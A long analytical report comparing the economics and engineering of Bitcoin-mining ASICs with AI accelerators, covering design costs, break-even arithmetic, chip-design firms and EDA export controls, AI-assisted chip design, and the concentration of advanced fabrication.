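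The old process was a real handicap. The energy an operation needs falls roughly in proportion to the size of a chip's features and to the square of its voltage. Xie, Davidson and colleagues, in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, give typical voltages of 1.2 volts at 130 nm and 0.9 volts at 28 nm. By that rule, the same circuit uses about eight times as much energy on the older process:

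(130 ÷ 28) × (1.2 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 8

A 40-fold lead despite an eight-fold handicap means that specialisation alone gave a gain of about 300 times. A 28 nm mining circuit designed by Magaki and colleagues supports this estimate. At ordinary voltage, it used about 1.6 joules per billion hashes, roughly 260 times less than their figure for the GPU.

Most of the gain comes from leaving out everything except the arithmetic. A double hash takes a few thousand small operations. A GPU runs each one as a separate instruction, and moving numbers in and out of registers uses far more energy than the operation itself. In a mining chip, each operation has its own circuit, which passes its result straight to the next one. Rotating a number by a fixed amount takes almost no energy because the designer only has to connect the wires in a different order.

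David Vorick, who ran the mining-chip company Obelisk, describes another, smaller saving in a 2019 talk. A chip can usually stop after 121 of the 128 rounds, because the result by then is enough to determine whether the hash will win. In *ASIC design for mining*, Vorick also estimates that people placing wires by hand do two to five times better than design software.

An older factory was good enough because the miners were competing with GPUs. A chip with a 300-fold advantage over them would still be far ahead after losing a factor of eight to an old manufacturing process. Once rivals had custom chips as well, the process mattered a great deal.

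### After everyone had a custom chip

Taylor counted more than 37 attempts to build mining ASICs by 2017. Start-ups with venture capital and experienced chip designers entered the industry in 2013, and it moved through a decade's worth of process nodes in about two and a half years.

| Chip or machine | Process node | Joules per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon 7970 GPU | 28 nm | 300 to 420 |
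| ASICMiner, early 2013 | 130 nm | 7.6 |
| Avalon, early 2013 | 110 nm | about 9 |
| BitFury, mid-2013 | 55 nm | 0.8 |
| HashFast and CoinTerra, late 2013 | 28 nm | more than 1.1 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9, on sale in 2017 | 16 nm | 0.1 |

BitFury's result shows that very good design can make up for an older process. Its engineers laid out the 55 nm chip by hand, and it used less energy than the first 28 nm chips from HashFast and CoinTerra, both of which went out of business. But Bitmain and others soon had 28 nm chips that matched or beat BitFury's, and BitFury then moved to 16 nm.

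Companies hurried because mining machines lose value quickly. Taylor found that mining difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7 percent every two weeks, so a machine's income in bitcoins halved about every 11 weeks. A machine earned 57 percent of its lifetime bitcoins in the first three months. One that arrived 11 weeks late would earn about half as many bitcoins, and some Butterfly Labs customers waited far longer.

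This pressure pushed the surviving companies towards the same factories. By 2019, Vorick said, only TSMC and Samsung really mattered for mining chips, and anything made at 28 nm or 65 nm was generally uncompetitive. At 16 or 14 nm, masks and the other costs of starting production at a foundry came to $3 million to $5 million, and chips took 75 to 100 days to come back. The companies that lasted often made their own chips, built the machines and ran the data centres.

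Intel began shipping a mining chip, Blockscale, in June 2022 and discontinued it in April 2023. According to Intel, a few dozen engineers brought the chip to market less than a year after finalising the design, and they also built the circuit boards, the controller and the software. Other large chipmakers never entered the market. Ahmad (2025), in *Could ASICs give bitcoin mining its PC moment?*, a post for the mining-hardware company Proto, suggests that cost, complexity and doubts about the industry's future put them off.

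According to CoinGeek, by 2025 Bitmain had 82 percent of the market for mining machines, MicroBT had 15 percent and Canaan had 2.1 percent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 6,950, well above the 4,174 that Akimitsu calculated for high-bandwidth memory. The University of Cambridge describes the hardware market as "highly oligopolistic". So the spread of design skills did not lead to a market with many sellers.

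Still, Bitmain's position looks weaker than its market share suggests. The Energy Mag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026) reports that five companies, including the newcomers Bitdeer and Auradine, released machines in 2025 that use little more than 10 joules per trillion hashes, making them roughly 600 times more efficient than ASICMiner's first chip. Buyers had more bargaining power than sellers, and by the end of the year even Bitmain was cutting prices. The Energy Mag (2025) reported that September that Bitmain and Bitdeer had already begun running machines themselves as orders slowed. If Bitmain stopped selling, miners could buy from other companies.

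### Who designed the chips and who made them

The design of Bitcoin-mining chips did spread beyond large companies, as people often say, but none of the teams in the 2012 race built a factory. Avalon used TSMC and Butterfly Labs used GlobalFoundries. 21 Inc closely guarded the details of its chip but still needed a factory that a government could have found, and it appears to have used Intel's 22 nm process.

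The number of useful factories fell as more designers entered the field. Vorick counted a couple of dozen foundries worldwide, but only two that mattered for mining. TSMC has since become more dominant, and its share of the pure-play foundry business reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

In 2013, a government trying to stop mining ASICs would have had to reach every foundry that offered a 130 nm or similar process. By 2019, it could have kept competitive chips off the market by reaching two companies. Miners with very cheap electricity might still have used older chips, but at a heavy disadvantage.

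Governments weren't trying to stop the miners, and a foundry would sell to two people with a few hundred thousand dollars. The race to build mining chips therefore shows how fast chip design can spread when anyone can buy fabrication, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a foundry is ordered to refuse customers.

### The gain over a GPU

How far AI chip designers could repeat the miners' success depends partly on how much they would gain from specialising. Magaki and colleagues designed and simulated servers full of custom 28 nm chips for several kinds of work, then compared the total cost of buying and running them with the cost of using GPUs.

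| Work | GPU | Lifetime cost with GPUs | Lifetime cost with custom chips | Gain in cost | Gain in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, per billion hashes per second | AMD 7970 | $3,404 | $3.22 | 1,057 times | about 820 times |
| Litecoin, per million hashes per second | AMD 7970 | $3,674 | $23.70 | 155 times | about 155 times |
| Neural network, per trillion operations per second | Nvidia K20X | $8,499 | $42.60 | 199 times | about 110 times |

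The 199-fold gain for neural networks no longer applies. If it did, it would seem to support the argument from simple chips, because a gain that large would be enough to make up for an old factory and a lot of clumsy engineering.

The K20X came out before Nvidia added Tensor Cores to its GPUs. The custom design also had an unusual advantage because it followed a published research chip that kept its data in on-chip memory. That approach worked for the image-recognition networks of the time but would not work for today's much larger models.

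Later comparisons with real chips found much smaller gains, such as the first TPU's 15-fold lead over the K80. By 2018, Google's second TPU was competing with Nvidia's V100, the first GPU with Tensor Cores. Xie and colleagues report that training an image-recognition network to the same accuracy cost a little over half as much on the TPU. Part of the saving came from the TPU needing 64 passes through the training data instead of 84. The comparison also used rental prices from two different cloud companies, so the real difference between the chips may have been smaller.

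In mining, by contrast, the gap between ASICs and GPUs never closed. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) still puts mining ASICs at 100 to 1,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. Nvidia had little reason to add hashing circuits to its GPUs, since they are useless for almost anything else, whereas matrix units served what had become its main business, neural networks.

### What happens when memory is the limit

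Bitcoin mining needs almost no memory, while AI accelerators depend on it. Some other cryptocurrencies fall in between because their inventors made mining depend on memory to reduce the advantage of custom chips.

Litecoin uses a function called scrypt, which repeatedly reads from a 128-kilobyte block of memory. Magaki and colleagues found that custom chips still beat GPUs by a factor of 155, about a seventh of their lead in bitcoin. Custom chips kept an advantage because 128 kilobytes is small enough to fit on the chip, so a designer can place a block of fast memory beside each hashing circuit. The chips were larger and ran cooler than bitcoin chips, since memory uses less power for its size than hashing logic.

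Ethereum's old mining function, Ethash, was harder to speed up with custom chips than Bitcoin's. It used a dataset of more than a gigabyte, far too large to fit on a chip, so the data had to come from separate memory chips. *Merged Bitcoin* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth, the speed at which those chips can deliver data, as the bottleneck for Ethash hardware. Custom design could do little to speed up memory that GPU makers could also buy. Bitmain's first Ethash machine, the Antminer E3 of 2018, was rated at about 180 million hashes per second on 800 watts, roughly what a group of well-tuned gaming GPUs could manage on the same power.

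Vorick was more optimistic about custom chips. He guessed that ASICs would still be 3 to 30 times better than GPUs at ProgPoW, a proposed replacement for Ethash meant to suit GPUs. He argued that GPUs, unlike mining chips, have to work under a wide range of conditions. But his guess was far below the gain in bitcoin, and he expected each memory-heavy chip to need its own memory system, refined over time.

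AI accelerators are closer to chips for Ethash, a mining function that needs a lot of memory, than to bitcoin chips. Xie and colleagues call most deep learning "ultimately memory-bound", meaning that the supply of data limits its speed. A team that copies the matrix grid perfectly still needs fast memory and a way to connect it. Vorick saw no reason to use interposers, the silicon bases that connect chips side by side, for bitcoin chips, but he thought they made sense for one currency whose mining function needs a lot of memory. TSMC's packaging for AI accelerators serves much the same purpose as these interposers.

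### Links, faults and wrong answers

Mining chips do not need to exchange data with each other. In a bitcoin machine, a small controller sends work to the chips and collects the rare winning nonce, so a slow connection is enough. If half the machines in a data centre lose power, the other half keep mining as before.

Magaki and colleagues' neural-network design linked up to 64 units in a grid. But they limited their claim to collections of independent jobs, which they distinguished from a supercomputer working on one tightly connected problem. Training a large model is the second kind of work. A mining company's experience running thousands of chips side by side would help with power and cooling, but not much with keeping the chips synchronized.

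Mining chips and AI chips can both survive some manufacturing defects. Vorick estimates that a single bad transistor might disable one-thirtieth of a mining chip, while the rest keeps working. AI chips can work around defects with spare parts, such as Ironwood's extra row of cells. The bigger problem is a circuit that runs but gives the wrong answer. In mining, other computers check every winning nonce before they accept the block, so a bad hash only wastes a little electricity. A wrong number in a training run can go unnoticed, which is why Ironwood has self-tests that a mining chip doesn't need.

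### A fixed target

SHA-256 has not changed since bitcoin began in 2009, so designers can spend months improving a small circuit by hand, knowing the result will still be useful. Vorick said in 2019 that every competitive mining chip was hand-tuned, which took 6 to 12 months even for a simple chip. AI chips were too complicated for hand-tuning, so their designers relied on layout software.

Some cryptocurrencies exploited this weakness by changing their mining function every six months, so any custom chip would be out of date soon after it arrived. Vorick thought the tactic worked at the time but would fail within a year or two, because at least two companies were developing more flexible mining chips.

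Neural networks change too, though less completely. Matrix multiplication has remained central, but number formats, model sizes and the traffic between chips have changed since 2015. An accelerator takes two to three years to develop, so its designers have to plan for models that do not exist yet. That favours companies that also build the models and can see what is coming, or that have enough money to try again when they guess wrong.

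### Software and money

The core of a bitcoin miner takes only a few lines of code. Its owner connects it to the internet, points it at a group of miners who share their winnings, and starts earning. Even so, Intel put a software architect on its mining chip from the first day, and its software team had worked through three virtual versions before the chip went to the factory. An AI accelerator needs far more software. Xie and colleagues describe how Google's driver for the first TPU had to translate each model into instructions the chip could run, and how Google changed the driver often to keep up with new applications.

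The way miners get paid was probably the enthusiasts' greatest advantage. A bitcoin machine produces money directly, so ASICMiner needed no customers, and Avalon's customers could work out what a machine would earn before ordering one. Someone who builds an AI chip needs either buyers who already have models, software and data centres, or a large enough workload of their own.

On the other hand, there is far more money in AI. The world's bitcoin miners together earned about $563 million a year in 2016, according to Magaki and colleagues, and the leading AI companies now spend many times that on chips. Investors who would never have funded ASICMiner's chip will fund an AI start-up's. They also take larger risks, since a single mistake at tape-out can now cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Ahmad. Money is therefore less of an obstacle in AI than a comparison with a $160,000 share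 sale would suggest, though the cost rules out hobbyists.

### From mining to the "age of bespoke silicon"

*Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how Bitcoin miners organised and financed a new industry whose machines outperformed anything from Intel, Nvidia or AMD by orders of magnitude. Taylor thought that users in other fields could do the same. In a passage that the Bitcoin Wiki quotes, he contrasted the miners' tiny budgets with chip projects "said to cost $100 million or more".

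Taylor was right that customers would start designing their own chips. On his university page, he notes that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Alibaba later developed chips for their own needs. He adds that his group proposed data centres full of neural-network ASICs before Google announced the TPU, although Google had been working on the chip since 2013. But these companies were among the richest in the world, and small groups of users did not take over AI chips as they had taken over mining.

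Some mining companies did move into AI chips. Bitmain was already developing them by 2017, and Xie and colleagues list it alongside Google and the British start-up Graphcore. Bitmain's affiliate Sophgo still makes AI chips. A company that has designed mining chips already knows how to lay out thousands of identical circuits, run them at very low voltage, cool them, and work with a leading foundry. These are some of the hardest parts of making an accelerator, so such a company has a real advantage over one that has only a diagram of a matrix grid.

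Universities have also become much better at designing chips. In 2017, Taylor's group and its partners at Cornell and the University of Michigan took a chip with 511 processor cores and a neural-network accelerator from first design to tape-out in less than a year. In 2019, his group taped out two complex chips on the same day. TSMC manufactured the 2017 chip, and GlobalFoundries manufactured the two from 2019.

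## What it takes to design an AI accelerator

Avalon's two founders developed their bitcoin-mining chip for $300,000 or less. An advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars to design, according to industry sources in The Star's *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026). Both sums are non-recurring engineering costs (NRE), paid before the first chip is sold. Small teams couldn't repeat what Avalon did if every AI chip cost that much to design, however regular its layout, but the cost depends heavily on the kind of chip and on which parts of the work the company can buy from someone else.

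### What the money pays for

Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, worked out what custom chips cost to design at eight process nodes, using prices from late 2016.

Front-end engineers decide what the chip will do, write its circuits in a hardware description language and test them in simulation. Back-end engineers then turn that description into a physical layout by placing the gates, routing the wires between them and checking that every signal arrives on time. The study puts back-end labour at about 13 cents per gate of original circuitry at 28 nm and 26 cents at 16 nm, where the foundry has to print the finest layers in two passes. Copying a finished block costs almost nothing, so a chip made of repeated blocks is cheaper to lay out than an irregular one with the same number of gates.

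Companies usually rent design software by the month. A licence for back-end tools cost $20,000 a month, while the engineer using it cost about $13,000 including overheads. Most designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and the expensive ones connect the chip to other hardware. At 16 nm, a memory interface cost $875,000 and a PCI Express link, which connects the chip to its server, cost $900,000. At 130 nm, each cost less than $300,000.

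Mask prices rise fastest as nodes shrink. A set cost $65,000 at 250 nm, $290,000 at 130 nm, $2.25 million at 28 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. Designing the package added about $105,000 at any node.

Applying these prices to the study's bitcoin and deep-learning chips at 16 nm gives the following breakdown, which adds up to almost exactly the study's own totals:

| Part of the NRE | Bitcoin chip | Deep-learning chip |
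|---|---|---|
| Front-end labour | $150,000 | $470,000 |
| Back-end labour | $90,000 | $400,000 |
| Design software | $170,000 | $720,000 |
| Licensed circuit blocks | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Masks | $5,700,000 | $5,700,000 |
| Package design | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Circuit board and system software | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Total | about $6.5 million | about $8.6 million |

The totals look similar only because both chips need the same masks. Everything else costs nearly four times as much for the deep-learning chip, which has 1.5 million gates of original circuitry to the bitcoin chip's 323,000 and needs a fast link to the rest of the system. The gap is wider between the cheapest versions of each chip. A bitcoin chip cost as little as $561,000 at 250 nm, but the deep-learning chip could not respond quickly enough on anything older than 40 nm, so its cheapest version cost $3.3 million.

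Even so, the deep-learning figure is probably too low for a current accelerator. Khazraee and colleagues laid out the bitcoin circuit themselves, but they estimated the labour for the deep-learning chip from a published research design that kept its data in on-chip memory. That design therefore had no interface to high-bandwidth memory, and this interface is among the hardest parts of a current chip to design.

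### When a custom chip pays for itself

By the same study's two-for-two rule of thumb, a custom chip at least breaks even if the company already spends more than twice the NRE on the computation and the chip more than halves the cost of each unit of work.

Suppose YouTube spends $30 million a year converting videos from one format to another, and a chip for the job would cost $10 million to develop. If the chip halves the running cost to $15 million, the first year costs $25 million including development. YouTube saves $5 million that year and $15 million in each later year.

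The two conditions can trade off against each other. If a company spends S on the work today and the chip makes it k times cheaper, the chip pays when:

S ÷ k + NRE < S, which is the same as S > NRE ÷ (1 − 1/k)

With k = 2, this gives the rule's minimum of twice the NRE. A chip that is only 20% cheaper (k = 1.25) still pays for itself if the company spends more than five times the NRE.

Khazraee and colleagues concluded that many accelerators should use old process nodes, because the saving on masks outweighs the loss of efficiency. For deep learning, 40 nm was the cheapest choice for a company spending between $3 million and $326 million on the work. AI companies moved to 3 nm instead, which is consistent with the study's reasoning because they spend billions.

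### Design costs at 3 nm

The most widely quoted estimates of chip design costs come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* reports IBS figures of about $40 million at 28 nm, $217 million at 7 nm, $416 million at 5 nm and $590 million at 3 nm. These are maximums, and actual spending can be lower. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) puts the cost of designing a 2 nm chip at $725 million.

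A typical chip probably costs less than this. IBS estimated in 2018 that a 5 nm chip would cost $542 million, but Semiconductor Engineering pointed out that if this were true, companies would be making only two or three such chips. The IBS figure for 28 nm is also about nine times the $4.3 million that Khazraee and colleagues calculated for their deep-learning chip at the same node. The two estimates cover different things. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, software makes up $314 million of the 2 nm figure, and verification (checking that the design is correct) makes up another $154 million. The deep-learning chip had little of either because it was one modest circuit copied many times.

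The half-billion figure for AI chips comes from industry sources who spoke to Reuters. Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* adds that supporting software and hardware could double it. The tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and usually takes about six months, according to Capital Brief, and the company may have to pay again if the first chips don't work.

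With an NRE of $500 million, the break-even formula gives a minimum workload of $1 billion for a chip that halves costs, and $2.5 billion for one that cuts them by 20 percent. Only the largest AI companies and cloud providers spend that much. They also have an easier target than the miners did, because a custom chip doesn't have to be better than Nvidia's to save them money. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is more than 70 percent, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. A company that designs its own chip keeps part of that margin, though it has to pay its own suppliers' margins.

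A government that cannot buy Nvidia's chips at any price has to weigh the cost of a domestic chip against the consequences of going without, and half a billion dollars is small compared with a national budget. Design cost is therefore a much greater barrier to start-ups and small groups than to states.

### Who designs accelerators now

Google is well ahead of the other companies that design accelerators mainly for their own use. Broadcom, Google's American design partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their combined computing power equaled that of two million Nvidia H100 GPUs, double the previous quarter's total. Amazon's chips also have a large outside user, Anthropic, which uses them alongside TPUs to develop and run its Claude models.

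Meta designs accelerators and, according to Asia Times, has made a chip called Vistara that lets its servers reuse memory from retired machines. The Standard reported in 2026 that Anthropic was hiring chip engineers but had given no timetable. The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Zhipu are at an early stage of developing chips.

The start-ups Cerebras, d-Matrix, Tenstorrent, Etched and MatX design AI chips, but the OECD found that no start-up had gained a significant share of the market. Asia Times suggests one reason is that a cloud company can tell whether it will use a chip before the chip exists, while a start-up has to guess what buyers will want when the chip arrives two or three years later.

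### Two chips that worked and two that slipped

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI considered building its own factories but dropped the idea because of the cost and time, and chose to design a chip instead. So one of the best-funded companies in AI judged that it could enter chip design but not manufacturing.

OpenAI's chip team, led by the former Google engineer Richard Ho, had about 20 engineers in October 2024, some of whom had worked on Google's TPUs, and 40 a few months later. Its chip, called Jalapeño, runs finished models and does not train them. OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI has not published the cost, so the industry estimate of up to $500 million is the best available guide.

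The results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's AI accelerator, are good for a first chip. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, on three public models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan and colleagues watched the runs in its lab. They considered Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, and found that Jalapeño and Rubin produced almost the same output per dollar. Rubin used a technique in which a small model drafts the next words in advance, and Jalapeño did not, so OpenAI's chip may yet pull ahead. But these tests used short, single exchanges, which are easier to tune for than the long sessions of AI agents. OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, with most of the production late in 2027.

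Google's first TPU, the older success, went from the start of design to deployment in 15 months, with about 75 people on the project. Google never published its cost. Later TPUs now ship in the hundreds of thousands each quarter.

Microsoft has had more trouble. It began work on its own AI chip around 2019, and Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several hundred people were working on it and that Microsoft had spent about $2 billion on all its chip projects. The company announced the chip, Maia, at the end of that year. *Microsoft's AI Chip Effort Falls Behind* (Ma and Liu, 2025) reported that the next version had slipped by at least six months, into 2026, after late design changes and departures from the team.

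Microsoft has since raised its ambitions for Maia, which from 2027 will be its main hardware for running AI across its products, in quantities that draw several gigawatts, according to *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Microsoft makes 'biggest bet yet' on its own silicon* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the Maia family, including the new Maia 300, will do most of the AI work behind Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. But Microsoft sought capacity from TSMC for more than 300,000 chips in 2027, according to *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026). If each chip drew two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 300,000 would draw 0.6 gigawatts, so several gigawatts would take several times as many chips.

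Meta cancelled its first inference chip in 2022 after a small test deployment went badly, and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. It has not disclosed the size of the team or the cost. Meta tried again, and by 2024 it was using its own chips to choose the posts and adverts that people see, a more stable workload than running the newest language models.

Four programmes are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that money or headcount decides the outcome. Microsoft had several times as many people as OpenAI and took much longer. OpenAI started later, when published designs were better and experienced TPU engineers were available to hire. It also had its own models to help and left a large part of the work to Broadcom.

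### Buying the hard parts ready-made

Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes OpenAI as doing the core design and Broadcom as adding specific knowledge. OpenAI decided how the chip would compute and move data. Broadcom turned that design into a physical chip and supplied the networking, and Celestica helped with the boards and racks.

Companies such as Broadcom and Marvell, another American firm, do this for many customers. Their most valuable products are the circuits at the edge of the chip. A matrix unit works with clean ones and zeros, but a circuit that sends 100 billion bits a second down a copper wire has to cope with noise, signal loss and heat. Engineers have to redesign and test these circuits for each process node, and a firm that has already done so can sell the result again. A new ASIC normally takes 18 months to two years, and Tom's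 Hardware names Broadcom's extensive reuse of its own logic as one reason Jalapeño was quicker. Broadcom designs chips with Google and OpenAI, among others, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it has a fifth customer that Broadcom has not named.

Nilesh Jasani, an investor writing in Asia Times, compares OpenAI's nine months with the decade Google needed to reach a chip as good as Ironwood. He argues that OpenAI rented that decade of experience rather than skipping it. This seems right, so the claim that many parties could design an AI chip should be narrowed to say that they can if an experienced American firm will sell them the hardest parts. A government could tell Broadcom and Marvell to refuse a customer, though the customer might turn to other design firms, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, or buy individual design blocks.

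Cadence, a large design-software company, sells such blocks for TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes, and the start-up Positron is using Cadence products for an inference chip. These blocks are useful only at the foundry they were made for. Jasani says that moving a finished design to another foundry takes months of rework. A designer who loses access to TSMC therefore also loses much of the design.

### Software, and how to need less of it

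A new accelerator can't run existing AI programs until someone writes software for it. Researchers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch. A compiler translates the model into instructions for the chip, and a library supplies kernels, small programs that carry out each operation as fast as the hardware allows. Nvidia has been building its version of this software, CUDA, since 2007, and most AI developers have learned to work with it. The OECD describes CUDA as essentially the industry standard and as one reason AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has struggled to catch up.

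The size of this burden depends on who will use the chip. AMD has to support thousands of customers with different models, and any of them may leave if their program runs badly. A company that builds a chip for its own models needs good kernels only for the operations those models use. For instance, OpenAI's own models didn't need a kernel for the form of attention in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, so OpenAI wrote one only when it wanted to run a DeepSeek model in a public test.

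Owning the models saves work, but kernels are still hard to write. OpenAI's engineers tune them almost at the level of individual machine instructions, and some kernels are about 3,000 lines long. Each new family of models needs new kernels.

AI coding agents are now reducing this work for everyone. Within two months, the Jalapeño team used OpenAI's agent Codex to get three freely downloadable models running well on the chip, none of which had been in its original plans. In selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Shan and colleagues concluded that Nvidia's software advantage is "potentially dead". Three models in a lab are too little evidence for that conclusion, and the team used an internal version of Codex that outsiders could not yet use. But OpenAI plans to sell that version to businesses, and other companies' agents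 are also improving. Software now protects Nvidia's position much less than it did in 2023, particularly against large companies that run their own models.

### Three firms sell most of the design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold 74 percent of the design-software market, by Akimitsu's count. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA belongs to a German group but does much of its work in the United States. The OECD groups the market slightly differently and includes Arm, a British company that sells processor designs. It finds that Synopsys, Cadence and Arm hold more than 60 percent of the market for design software and 70 percent of that for ready-made circuit blocks.

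Design software made up about a twelfth of the cost of the 16 nm deep-learning chip in *Moonwalk*. As with gallium, the price matters much less than the suppliers' power to refuse to sell. The software companies also work with each foundry to build its manufacturing rules into their tools, so a rival needs the foundry's cooperation to make a tool that produces designs the foundry will accept.

The United States tried using this power in late May 2025, when the Commerce Department told the three companies that they needed licences to sell design software to China. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecast and told its staff in China to stop sales and services. The department lifted the restriction in early July, as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to speed up its exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. A narrower rule from 2022 stayed in place. It covers software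 for designing the newest type of transistor, which TSMC uses at 2 nm.

A few letters stopped sales within days, so the government can clearly restrict this step. It is much less clear how long the restriction would have remained effective. Installed design software keeps working until its licence runs out, and five or six weeks was too short to cause Chinese designers serious trouble. China also has its own design-software companies, whose tools are strongest at older nodes. A long ban would probably slow new designs at advanced nodes first, while giving those companies more customers and more reason to improve. The restriction also proved easy to bargain away, so it is a poor basis for a control meant to last for years.

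### What AI agents had designed by late 2026

AI is now changing the other large cost of design, skilled labour, and the potential saving is greatest for the most advanced chips. For the 16 nm deep-learning chip in *Moonwalk*, labour came to about $1 million out of $8.6 million, so even free labour would cut the cost by only about an eighth. In the IBS estimate for a 2 nm chip, software and verification alone make up almost two-thirds of the cost, and both consist largely of people writing and checking code, which AI does well.

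Jalapeño is the best evidence from a commercial accelerator that AI can help design chips. OpenAI's engineers used its models to explore ways of building the chip, speed up measuring and checking, and improve the arithmetic circuits. AI reduced the area of the matrix units by 10 percent and the vector units by 8 percent, which left room for more computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the effect on the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. But nobody outside the project can tell how much of the time saved came from AI and how much from Broadcom's ready-made circuits. People led the design throughout, and the models worked on parts of it.

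Google had used AI in a similar way in 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system, in which language models propose and test changes to code, suggested removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU.

Agents have also designed complete chips, though ones much simpler than accelerators. In 2023, researchers at New York University had GPT-4 write the circuit description for a small 8-bit processor in a long conversation with an engineer, then sent the design to a foundry to be made at 130 nm. In March 2026, the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had designed a basic processor core in 12 hours without human help, going from a 219-word specification to a finished layout. That includes both front-end and back-end work, which would take a small team months. The core had no high-bandwidth memory and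 no fast links to other chips. Verkor also tested it only in simulation, using an academic model of a 7 nm process that no factory runs. To make the chip, someone would have to redo the layout with a real foundry's manufacturing rules and pay for a set of masks.

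## Who can fabricate advanced logic chips

An AI agent can lay out a simple processor overnight, but a foundry still needs months to turn a layout into working chips. Only TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC make logic chips in volume at 7 nm or better. All four depend on a few equipment makers, and SMIC can't buy the most important machine, the EUV lithography scanner.

### How a foundry prints a chip

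Fabrication starts with a polished silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. A deposition machine covers it with a thin film, and a second machine coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the design, and projects a shrunken image of it onto one small patch at a time until the whole wafer is covered. A chemical washes away the photoresist that the light changed, and an etching machine cuts into the film wherever it is now bare. The foundry then cleans off the remaining photoresist, leaving one patterned layer on the wafer.

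The foundry repeats this cycle dozens of times, building the transistors first and then the metal wires that connect them. Between cycles, it fires atoms into the silicon to change its conductivity, fills trenches with metal, polishes the surface flat and checks the result.

Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps, so a foundry can be good at every step and still throw away most of what it makes. If each step spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37 percent would survive (0.999^1000). If the rate were one in ten thousand, 90 percent would survive.

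### What EUV light does

The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print. In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the narrowest possible line is:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can gather. The factor k covers various optical tricks, and it can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, so engineers call them immersion machines. Their aperture is 1.35. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33:

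DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10 nm

Real machines come fairly close to these limits, at about 38 nm for DUV and 13 nm for EUV. In one exposure, a DUV machine can therefore print lines no closer than about 76 nm apart. The finest wires on TSMC's 7 nm chips are about 40 nm apart, and those on its 5 nm chips about 28 nm. Node names are now labels for generations, like 4G and 5G, as Grunewald and Phenicie explain, so nothing on either chip has to measure 7 or 5 nm.

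A foundry can still make these chips with DUV light by exposing the same layer several times, a method called multiple patterning. It prints and etches every second line, then prints the lines in between with another mask. Two passes give a line every 38 nm, roughly what a 7 nm process needs, and four give a line every 19 nm, finer than a 5 nm process needs. In a variant, the foundry grows a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two lines in its place.

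Every extra pass means more coating, exposing, etching and cleaning. The wafer spends longer in the factory, the foundry needs more machines for the same output, and each new set of lines has to align with the last to within a few nanometres. TSMC accepted these drawbacks when it began making 7 nm chips with DUV light in 2018. By 2020 it was using EUV for its 5 nm chips.

EUV replaces several of these passes with one, but the light is very hard to produce and control. A laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a hot gas that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

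### Four companies at 7 nm or better

Grunewald and Phenicie give the dates when each company reached volume production at 7 nm or its equivalent.

| Company | Reached 7 nm | Most advanced process in late 2026 | Light for the finest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2018 | 2 nm | EUV |
| Samsung | 2019 | 2 nm | EUV |
| Intel | 2021 | 18A, comparable to 2 nm | EUV |
| SMIC | 2023 | N+3, between 7 nm and 5 nm | DUV, several exposures |

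Samsung and Intel give chip designers a possible alternative to TSMC. They do little to weaken government control, since Intel is American and Samsung is based in South Korea, a close American ally.

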